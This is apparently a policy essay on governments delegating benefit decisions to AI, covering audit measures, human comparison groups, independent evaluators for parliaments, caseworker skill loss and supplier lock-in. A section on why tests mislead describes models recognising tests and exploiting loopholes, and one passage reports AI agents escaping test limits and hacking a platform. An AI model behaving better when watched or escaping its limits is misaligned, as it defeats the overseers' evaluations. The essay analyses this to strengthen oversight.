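Patients have never understood most of what their doctors do, but they can tell whether they got better, compare experiences with other patients and change doctors. Few feel that they have lost control of their health. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports extending this attitude to government. As Rost explains it, Raz considers an authority legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people must be able to assess the authority's track record, but they don't have to follow its reasoning. Voters could then let an AI system decide benefit claims as long as they could see that the right people were getting paid.

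AI could also make checking much easier. A claimants' association that previously read 50 refusals a year could have an AI read all 12,000 decisions made each month and look for groups that do badly. AI also does not always mislead people. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

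This argument is convincing where results appear quickly, people agree on what a good result is, and someone outside the ministry can measure it. Germany's automated tax assessments probably meet these conditions, since a taxpayer or her accountant can redo the calculation. A city could also judge an AI traffic system by journey times and accidents without knowing how it sets the lights.

The argument that citizens can judge an AI system by its results is much less convincing when the system's decisions hide the evidence. If an AI system decides which prisoners to release, nobody learns how the ones it kept in prison would have behaved if released. When judging doctors, patients also rely on many checks that they never see. Regulators license doctors, researchers compare treatments with control groups, and another doctor can give a second opinion. A government that hands all its benefit decisions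 to one AI system has no similar checks unless it sets them up.

AI checkers are useful only if they get the data and make different mistakes from the system they check. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrongful refusals. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If both run on the same model, 20% may get through, and if the benefits system runs on that model too, the share could be higher. Human reviewers also have limits. Raz restricts his argument to cases in which people can evaluate the authority independently, and Rost argues that a very large gap in ability between the two threatens this condition. If reviewers cannot tell a correct decision from one that is only plausible, the error rate they report measures only how often they disagree with the system.

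### Measures, appeals and citizens' panels

Parliament should choose the outcome measures before the delegation begins, because a ministry that chooses them afterwards can pick the ones that improved. The law should also fix the publication date and give the job of collecting the figures to someone other than the ministry or supplier. For housing benefit, the measures could look like this:

| Measure | How to meet it without helping claimants | Safeguard |
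|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that are wrong | Count only the errors that claimants report. | Reviewers decide a random sample of claims again. |
| Days until payment | Refuse incomplete claims and restart the clock. | Count from the claimant's first application. |
| Share of appeals that succeed | Give in before the hearing and leave the case out. | Count every refusal that the ministry reverses. |
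| Evictions within a year of a refusal | Leave out people who move away. | The audit office takes the figures from court records. |

Each figure should also appear separately for groups that the system might treat differently. Maskin and Tirole show in *The Politician and the Judge* that officials who face re-election may pander to public opinion and give too little weight to minorities' welfare. A supplier that wants its delegation renewed has a similar incentive. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 8% for 10,000 ordinary claims a month and rises from 10% to 16% for 2,000 claims from people with irregular earnings. The overall rate still falls to 9.3%, so the minister can truthfully announce an improvement.

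Appeal figures are easy to misread. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that the American insurer UnitedHealth used in connection with care for older patients. The families who sued allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide.

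Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, ten people appeal and nine win. Critics can correctly report that 90% of appeals succeeded, and the ministry that it reversed only 0.9% of its refusals. But the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%, because nobody has examined the other 990. A ministry should therefore publish the number of refusals, appeals and successful appeals together, along with the error rate in a random sample of cases that nobody appealed. The sample should include approvals, since people rarely appeal when they receive money by mistake.

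A citizens' panel could consider questions that figures cannot settle, such as whether paying people a week sooner is worth an extra 50 wrongful refusals. Parliament might draw 30 people by lot each year and pay them for four weekends. They would read 100 anonymised decisions chosen at random, question the minister, the supplier, caseworkers and claimants, and publish their conclusions two months before parliament votes on renewal. They could also propose new measures for the next term. If 5% of the population claims the benefit, a random panel of 30 has about a 21% chance of including no claimants, so the law should reserve some seats for them.

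*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that people regard humans as more legitimate than AI systems for holding AI to account. That is a reason for panel members to read actual decisions, even if they also use AI to search for patterns. Someone independent of the ministry should prepare their material, since Fulay's experiment suggests that a well-designed display can change how people feel about a decision even when the decision stays the same.

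### A human-run comparison group

The best way to restore the comparison between AI and human decisions is to keep sending some claims to people. A computer assigns each claim at random either to the AI system or to a caseworker, who works under the same rules and does not see the system's recommendation. Without random assignment, a ministry would tend to give caseworkers the difficult claims, which would make their decisions look worse than the system's. Independent reviewers then decide a sample of claims from each group afresh, without knowing who decided them first, and the ministry corrects any errors they find.

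The number of claims needed depends on how small a difference parliament wants to detect. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the groups have the same error rate. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling a 10% error rate from 12% therefore requires 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 claims in each group.

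Suppose the ministry sends caseworkers 5% of its 12,000 monthly claims, or 600. If each caseworker handles 80 claims a month, the ministry needs eight caseworkers, and the work keeps them in practice.

| Error rates to tell apart | Claims in each group | Time at 600 claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | about 700 | 5 weeks |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 | 6 to 7 months |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 | just over 2 years |

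A three-year delegation therefore allows several comparisons that could detect a two-point difference, but probably only one that could detect a one-point difference. Small groups of claimants are harder to protect. If caseworkers receive 5% of the 2,000 monthly claims from people with irregular earnings, they decide 100 a month and would need more than three years to reach 3,800. The ministry could send them 30% of this group's claims, which would bring the wait back to between six and seven months.

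Reviewers also cost money. Checking 3,800 claims from each group at an hour per claim takes 7,600 hours, or a year's work for nearly five people. If caseworkers are scarcer than reviewers, the ministry can review three AI decisions for every human one. Caseworkers then need to decide only about 2,500 claims, but total reviews rise to about 9,800.

A ministry that wanted a favourable result could run a small test. With 500 claims in each group, it would miss a difference between 10% and 12% about five times in six, and could announce that it had found no significant difference between the AI system and people. It could also check the figures repeatedly and publish when they looked good. Five checks at the 5% level raise the chance of finding a "significant" difference where none exists to about 14%. Parliament can prevent both by writing the sample size and the date of the comparison into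 the law that delegates the decisions.

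## Independent evaluators for legislatures

A law that fixes the sample size and date of a comparison helps only if someone other than the ministry runs the comparison and reports the result to parliament. A ministry that reports failures in an AI system it bought has to admit a mistake, and the supplier may lose the contract. Legislators who hear only from the ministry and the supplier cannot tell whether the system works well, so they have no sound basis for revoking the power delegated to it.

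Suppose parliament thinks there is an 80% chance that its housing benefit system works well, and that the ministry would recommend renewal for 95% of good systems and 85% of bad ones. A recommendation to renew should raise parliament's estimate only to about 82%. If an independent evaluator would instead report favourably on 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, a favourable report would raise the estimate from 80% to about 95%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 33%.

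American legislators had trouble getting independent technical advice long before AI. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their advice on scientific programmes from "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs access to the system and the ministry's records, and proof that the version it tests is the one deciding claims. Its staff need to understand both machine learning and housing benefit rules. Neither the ministry nor the supplier should choose or pay the evaluator. Such independence is still unusual. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they select.

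The evaluator must also finish its work while the model is still in use, and it needs a legal duty to report directly to parliament before the vote. Governments do not always arrange this. The evaluation of the NHS's data platform, for example, is due after the decision on whether to keep the contract.

A report is valuable only if parliament can still act on it. Suppose that keeping a bad system for another term does €60 million of harm and that ending the delegation costs €20 million. With no report, parliament should renew the delegation, at an expected loss of €12 million. The evaluator described above would cut that loss to €7.2 million, so the report is worth €4.8 million. It is worth nothing if it arrives after the vote. It is also worth nothing if ending the delegation costs €50 million, because parliament would then do better to keep the system even if the evaluator condemned it.

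### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents, and executive agencies had to give OTA information when it asked. Its reports compared options without recommending one.

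OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped the agency's permanent staff at 143 for most of its last decade, but the agency also relied heavily on contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in all.

Both supporters and opponents complained that OTA was slow. A full study could take 18 months or more, and some came out after Congress had decided. Some Republicans also considered OTA biased, especially after it cast doubt on President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that OTA had seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

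Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government. Senate Republicans argued that the Congressional Research Service could "probably" pick up many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the time. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, admitted that OTA had done a good job but said other agencies did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye objected that the General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called, employed auditors, not scientists. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*.

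Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. But the law forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities, and Congress might have to amend it before the office could test AI models itself.

In October 2026, five House members from both parties proposed a successor, the Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks. The bill does not specify any funding, and similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members keep asking it questions.

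### What GAO has replaced

GAO began assessing technologies for Congress in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. The team grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). That is more than OTA's permanent staff. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations.

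GAO has therefore replaced much of OTA's expertise, but not the board that gave both parties a share of the responsibility for OTA's work. As of 2020, Congress also had not written technology assessment into GAO's legal duties. It gave its instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills, and such instructions are easier to change than a law.

GAO's assessments also mostly cover whole fields of technology. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 that GAO has published or started since 2019. Eight have AI in the title, on subjects such as drug development and medical diagnosis. Two others, on algorithms that federal police use in forensic work, are closest to the delegations discussed here. GAO could still examine a benefits system in an ordinary audit, and its legal right to see agency records would help.

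### POST and TAB

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is best known for its four-page briefings to members of both Houses. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees it. The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), founded in 1990, writes much longer studies on topics that a parliamentary committee chooses. The Bundestag pays for TAB, but a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract that comes up for renewal every few years.

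Both offices have outlived OTA, perhaps partly because they are small and cheap. POST's format suits a member who needs to understand a subject before a debate, and TAB's suits a committee preparing a law. TAB's contract lets parliament draw on a university's scientists and replace them if their work is poor. But neither office can make a ministry or supplier let it inspect an AI system. On their own, they could help parliament ask better questions about a benefits system, but they could not check the answers.

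### Whom the AI institutes serve

Governments have set up newer bodies with much more experience of testing AI models, but these mostly serve the executive.

| Body | Whom it answers to | Access it can compel | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's technology team | Congress | Agency records | Legislature |
| POST | UK Parliament | None | Legislature |
| TAB | A Bundestag committee | None | Legislature |
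| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | None | Executive |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | None | Executive |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | None itself, but it can ask the Commission to demand information | Executive |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | No legislative committee; the state enforces the duty to have an audit | Large developers must undergo a yearly audit | Neither directly |

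The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models with their developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises its work but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. The government had earlier promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In October 2026 it proposed a power to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, though the government would hold that power, not Parliament.

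MPs can question AISI in committee, as they did that October, but they often get its findings through ministers. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what the government made of this (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. According to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and promised to publish it. Parliament learned of the warning quickly, but only because the prime minister chose to share it.

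The American centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). A House committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make it accountable to Congress.

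The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to risks from general-purpose AI models. The Commission can then demand information from the supplier and access to the model. This is the strongest power of its kind, but it belongs to the Commission, whose delegated acts the European Parliament is supposed to check.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. Legislators could learn something from these audits about how carefully a developer works, but not whether a housing office that uses the developer's model is refusing the wrong people.

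The bodies that know how to test models therefore work mostly for governments, and those that work for legislatures mostly lack access to the models. A parliament that delegates decisions can easily secure this access, because the government is the supplier's customer. The law can require every contract to give parliament's evaluator access to the system, and forbid the ministry to use a system whose supplier refuses. AISI cannot impose such a condition on companies that sell to the general public.

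### Why tests can mislead

Even an evaluator with full access can get the wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Test cases may be tidier than real ones, or the model may have seen similar questions in training. An evaluator can also underestimate what a model can do by giving it poor instructions or too few tools.

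The report adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release. If training rewarded a model for careful answers on cases that looked like exam questions, it may be more careful whenever a case looks like one, even without any plan to deceive. A supplier could also deliberately design a model to behave better in tests, much as Volkswagen installed software that cut its cars' emissions during official tests.

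Suppose a benefits system recognises 70% of test claims as tests and decides 4% of those wrongly, but wrongly decides 10% of real claims and of the tests it doesn't recognise. The evaluator will measure an error rate of 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.8%. Testing more claims will make this figure more precise but won't bring it closer to the 10% error rate on real claims.

For a system already in use, the best remedy is to rely less on tests. Having reviewers decide a random sample of past claims again avoids the problem, because the system could not have predicted which claims they would pick. The evaluator can also mix invented claims in with real ones and check whether the system treats them like similar real claims. Neither method works before a system has made any decisions, so parliament should treat good results from early tests as a reason to start the system on a small share of claims.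 Past decisions also reveal little about rare failures or how the system would behave in new circumstances.

### Capture, duplication and delay

An evaluator can come under the control of the people it is meant to check. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and has had no permanent head since 2025. In November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a White House budget official, to lead it for 15 years. A Senate aide said this bypassed the bipartisan process through which Congress helps choose the head of its own watchdog (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). Ueland says he is not "a plant" and has promised to oversee the administration he helped run. Senate Democrats want a bipartisan choice (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

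Politicians can also influence an evaluator through its budget. In May a House committee backed a 25% cut to GAO's budget, while a Senate draft in November would raise it by nearly 6% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). Suppliers can gain influence through jobs. Onwurah also complained in the letter that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, planned to stay on after taking a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic. The proposed Congressional Office of Technology could have a similar problem, because it might borrow staff from industry for up to a year.

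These are good reasons to design an evaluator carefully, but parliament still needs one, because otherwise it would have to rely on the ministry and the supplier, which have a stake in every result. Parliament could appoint the evaluator's head by a two-thirds vote, set its budget for a whole delegation term, and bar its senior staff from working for a supplier for two years after they leave. The minority of members who can demand a review should also be able to commission a study, so that the governing majority cannot stop the evaluator from examining an embarrassing subject. A determined majority could still close the office, as happened to OTA.

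Packard's complaint about duplication is partly right. A parliament would waste money building its own version of AISI to measure models' general capabilities when it could use AISI's published results. But AISI does not check how a housing office decides claims, and parliament can't rely on the ministry's figures for this because those are what it needs to verify. That work can be fairly cheap, since the comparison with caseworkers described earlier needs only about five reviewers for a year.

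Delay is harder to deal with. If a study takes 18 months and the supplier replaces its model every nine, the model it tested will be two versions old when the study appears. The evaluator therefore needs permanent access and a set of tests that it can repeat on each new version. The American bill's two-week limit may leave enough time to repeat a test but not to design a good one. If the evaluator still cannot finish before the vote, the housing benefit calendar limits renewal to one year, so the ministry would lose more than it gained by holding the evaluator up.

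## Keeping enough people who can do the work

Even if an evaluator finds an AI benefits system unfit for use in time, and parliament votes to stop delegating decisions to it, somebody still has to decide the claims that arrive the following week. While the AI decides claims well, the ministry has little day-to-day reason to employ people who could do it instead, so it can lose those people without anyone choosing to let them go.

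### What happens to the people who stay

The classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), describes plants where operators who had once controlled the process by hand now watched a computer do it and stepped in when something went wrong. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over only when the process is behaving oddly and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

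A ministry usually has months to take over from an AI system, so its staff need quick reactions less than plant operators do. Bainbridge's point about knowledge is more relevant to them. She argued that people learn how a process behaves by working on it and seeing the results, and remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. A caseworker who has decided thousands of claims knows which employers send late payslips and which gaps in a claimant's records are usually innocent, but she may never have written any of this down.

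Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills. A delegation may therefore look safest in its first few years, when the people overseeing it are people who used to decide claims themselves. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A finance ministry that saw how rarely they step in would probably conclude that training needs less money.

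Automation also changes which cases people see. The IT provider for Austria's social security institutions built a tool that handled simple claims, according to the OECD's *Building an AI-ready workforce*. Caseworkers then dealt mostly with complex claims and felt that their work had become harder. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of its AI systems, raises a similar concern about officers who must resolve whatever the software cannot. Handling difficult cases may keep a few experts sharp, but new recruits have to learn on simple claims, which are the first ones a ministry automates.

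### What outsourcing did to governments

Governments have lost skills this way before. Milward and Provan's *Governing the Hollow State* uses "hollow state" as a metaphor for governments' growing use of third parties, often non-profits, to deliver social services in their name. According to Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015), one could search for days in parts of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand without finding a government employee who delivers mental health care or job training. The article acknowledges that contractors can perform reasonably well under some conditions. Problems arise when a government wants to check or change what they do.

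An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes a public agency whose staff depended on reports that their software vendor had not updated in years. The staff suspected that a recent change had introduced errors, but they had only anecdotes, which the vendor dismissed. Outside researchers later found a widespread pattern of unusual outcomes that only a bug could explain.

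A government can lose more of the people who know how to do its work by delegating to AI than by outsourcing. When a ministry hires a contractor, those people work for the contractor, and the ministry may be able to take them back along with the work, as happened with probation staff in England and Wales. But if AI replaces the caseworkers who decide housing benefit claims, the ministry may later find nobody to hire, because no other employer needs people to do that work.

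### How fast a workforce shrinks

Suppose a national benefits agency has 5,000 caseworkers when AI takes over their work. Each year 12% of them leave, and the agency hires nobody. After t years it has

N = 5,000 × 0.88ᵗ

Suppose also that it would need 4,000 caseworkers to take the work back. It falls below that number after about 21 months, well before a three-year delegation ends.

| Years without hiring | Caseworkers left | Shortfall | Time to train enough people |
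|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 3,410 | 590 | 1 year |
| 5 | about 2,640 | 1,360 | 2 years |
| 10 | about 1,390 | 2,610 | 4 years |

The training times are based on the assumptions that a recruit needs a year to learn the job, that the agency can spare one caseworker in four to teach, and that each teacher takes two recruits. If 12% of existing staff still leave every year, the workforce can grow by at most 38% a year. Waiting until year ten instead of year five doubles the training time because fewer caseworkers are left to teach. The times are optimistic because they exclude time spent recruiting and require every recruit to finish the course and be able to teach the following year.

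The people left can also do less work than the same number could before. If caseworkers who are out of practice work at four-fifths of their old speed, 2,640 of them do the work of about 2,110.

The best people may leave first. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) points out that a job in which AI does most of the work builds little skill, which gives workers who can move a reason to look for another. Most ministries have standard pay bands, which make it hard to outbid other employers for these workers.

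Their paper also helps explain why a sensible manager might let skills decline. In the model, AI does a task better than the worker when it works, but it sometimes fails. Giving the worker more to do lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need later. As a rough illustration, suppose AI decides 95% of claims correctly and caseworkers 85%. Sending a tenth of claims to caseworkers lowers accuracy by about one percentage point this year. If that practice makes caseworkers 15 points more accurate next year than they would be without it, it raises accuracy overall only if the AI is unavailable more than about 6% of the time.

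Most ministries would not buy a system that failed so often, so a manager who counts only correct decisions will stop the practice. But caseworkers would also be needed if voters wanted to end the delegation while the software was running perfectly, and the manager's targets don't reflect the value of being able to do that. Parliament therefore has to require the practice and pay for it.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

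The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall.

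This was an observational study, and the earlier and later groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which makes the result more striking. But the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find, and the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes that last result as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

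*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% before and 36.3% afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

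Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though they caution that doctors may improve with time anyway.

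This is encouraging for a ministry whose caseworkers use AI as an assistant. It is much weaker evidence about handing decisions over to AI entirely, because all these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves while the AI marked possible polyps on a screen. A former caseworker who has not decided a claim for five years has had no comparable practice.

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly assigned some of them AI assistance. Those with AI were not significantly faster on average, and they ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior, and the AI group scored 17% lower on a test afterwards. Developers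 who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

Experiments with other tasks had similar results. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without an AI tutor. Unrestricted access raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their results in a later exam without AI by 17%. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. Those given AI help did worse on reading and mathematics after it ended and were more likely to give up.

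Most of this research covers minutes or weeks, and people may do badly just after losing a tool because they are annoyed or need time to adjust. In a more favourable result, customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system was down. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small Polish study, found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later. AI may teach learners more when it shows them what they missed than when it does the task for them.

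The OECD notes that research on how AI affects public-sector workers is limited, and its Austrian example relies on staff perceptions rather than a test of their decisions. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that tools such as chatbots and eligibility algorithms can erode institutional knowledge in American state and local government. A ministry should probably assume that experienced caseworkers will recover their skills fairly quickly if they keep deciding some claims, and that recruits who only watch AI decide claims will not learn the job.

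### What it costs to keep people ready

The agency could keep 4,000 full-time caseworkers. At €50,000 each, that would cost €200 million a year and cancel most of the savings from using AI. The cheaper options below assume the same salary for caseworkers and €100,000 for technical staff.

| Remedy | What the agency keeps | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide 5% of claims | 200 caseworkers in full practice | €10 million | Far too few to take over |
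| 4,000 officials each decide claims for two months a year | A full workforce in partial practice | €33 million | They need other useful work for ten months |
| Train 480 recruits a year | Replacements for the 12% who leave | €36 million, including teachers | Recruits need simple claims to learn on |
| 20 people document rules and past cases | Written knowledge | €1 million | Much of the job is hard to write down |
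| In-house technical team of 30 | The ability to check and replace software | €3 million | They cannot decide claims |

Reserving 5% of claims for people is enough to compare their decisions with the AI's, but it doesn't keep enough caseworkers to take over quickly from the AI. Under the training assumptions above, expanding from 200 caseworkers to 4,000 would take ten years.

Rotation does much better because it spreads a small amount of practice over many people. If 4,000 officials spend two months a year on claims, they decide about a sixth of all claims. For the other ten months they could handle appeals, advise claimants or investigate fraud, which would keep them familiar with the rules. Rotation works only alongside recruitment, since otherwise the pool of officials shrinks by 12% a year. Together they cost about €69 million, roughly a third as much as the full-time workforce.

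Rotation can also harm claimants. If each full-time caseworker decides 80 claims a month, a sixth of the agency's monthly claims is about 53,000. If people get 12% of these wrong and the AI would get 10% wrong, rotation would cause nearly 1,100 extra wrong decisions a month. Reviewers can catch some of them, and the agency can assign claims at random so that no group always gets the less accurate service. But someone who loses a month's rent because an official needed practice has a fair complaint, and parliament should consider it when setting the share.

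The quality of the practice matters as well as the amount. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Singh and colleagues list modern equivalents, including settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access to AI, and rules that make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The order matters because a caseworker who reads the AI's recommendation first mostly practises agreeing with it.

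Documentation is cheap and a ministry should always have it, but Bainbridge doubted how much it could help. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, so operators have to fill in the gaps, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. A file of 500 difficult past claims, with the reasons for each decision, would probably help a recruit more than a longer manual.

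An in-house technical team would have helped the agency whose vendor dismissed its staff's suspicions. The summary of a roundtable held by ANZSOG, a school of government in Australia and New Zealand, suggests combining central teams with smaller ones inside agencies. Consultants can fill gaps, but the National Audit Office (2025), which audits the British government, advises public bodies to start by assuming that their own staff are the best use of resources. A technical team mainly makes it easier to replace one AI system with another, and a government may wonder whether it needs anything beyond such a team.

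### Is it enough to judge the work and appoint another AI?

People give up skills all the time without losing control of their lives. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, mentions navigating by the stars and calculating with logarithm tables. Yao argues that the serious danger is "capacity dissolution", in which people can no longer explain, challenge or revise the work they have delegated. This can happen even where specialists keep their skills, and it doesn't necessarily happen when someone stops doing a routine calculation.

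On this view, the agency needs people who can set the system's goals, recognise a decision that makes no sense and appoint a replacement. A second AI system might take over in weeks, while rebuilding a human workforce could take years. If AI also decides claims more accurately than people, returning to caseworkers would harm the claimants the revocation was meant to protect.

Judging a decision often requires much the same knowledge as making it. Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired debugging and code reading, which developers need to supervise AI. Someone who has never decided a housing benefit claim may not notice that the system misreads irregular earnings. Defenders of judging alone could answer that a few dozen expert reviewers are enough, but reviewers who decide a sample of claims afresh are doing the work themselves. Both positions therefore require some people who can do the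 work, and they differ on how many.

A second AI also needs past decisions to train on and a standard to be judged by. After ten years of full delegation, the first system will have made nearly all the recent decisions on file, including some mistakes. A supplier that trains a replacement on them may reproduce the faults that led parliament to revoke the delegation. This is another reason to reserve some claims for people to decide independently, since their decisions provide a better standard for the new system.

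Some reasons for taking back decisions rule out using any AI system. A court might forbid automated decisions on benefits, much as Albania's Constitutional Court held that AI cannot transfer public powers. Researchers might find a flaw that all the leading models share, or voters might want people to make these decisions. Yao argues that refusing a system preserves agency only if people can do something after they refuse.

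Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agency will have to withdraw its system within ten years, and that in 30% of those cases the reason also rules out a second AI. Having a second AI ready then cuts the chance of needing a full human workforce from 10% to 3%. At those odds, an instrumentalist could reasonably keep far fewer caseworkers, but someone who values revocability for the sake of equal control could not reasonably cut as many.

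The number of people a government keeps should depend on the task. For rule-based work such as Germany's automated tax assessments, a second system and a modest number of experts may be enough. Benefit claims require more discretion and mistakes do more harm, which justifies a larger pool. The agency might have a second AI ready for simple claims and keep 1,000 caseworkers for the rest. That would be much cheaper than keeping 4,000, but returning every claim to people would take about five years, and parliament should know this when it votes on the delegation.

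## Switching costs and dependence on one provider

The ministry can hand benefit claims to a second AI system within weeks only if it can afford to change suppliers. Switching costs are whatever a government loses or spends in making such a change. Lock-in occurs when these costs are so high that the government keeps its current arrangement even though a better one is available.

Most AI services run on cloud computing, and fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, according to the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA found that many customers think the costs of moving outweigh the benefits, so the low switching rate doesn't necessarily mean that customers are happy with their provider. It also found that the two largest providers, Microsoft and Amazon, have for years earned returns well above their cost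 of capital, which would be difficult if customers could easily leave.

### What a government pays to leave

Suppose a ministry has used one supplier's AI system for ten years to decide housing benefit claims. The figures below are invented, but most public AI systems would involve the same six costs.

| Cost | Without preparation | With preparation | How the ministry prepares |
|---|---|---|---|
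| Data formats | £25m | £4m | It exports its records every month in a format any supplier can read. |
| Connections to other systems | £40m | £10m | It owns the software that links the AI to tax and payment systems. |
| Staff habits | £10m | £5m | It has some staff use a second system. |
| Revalidation | £15m | £6m | It keeps a set of past claims for testing any new system. |
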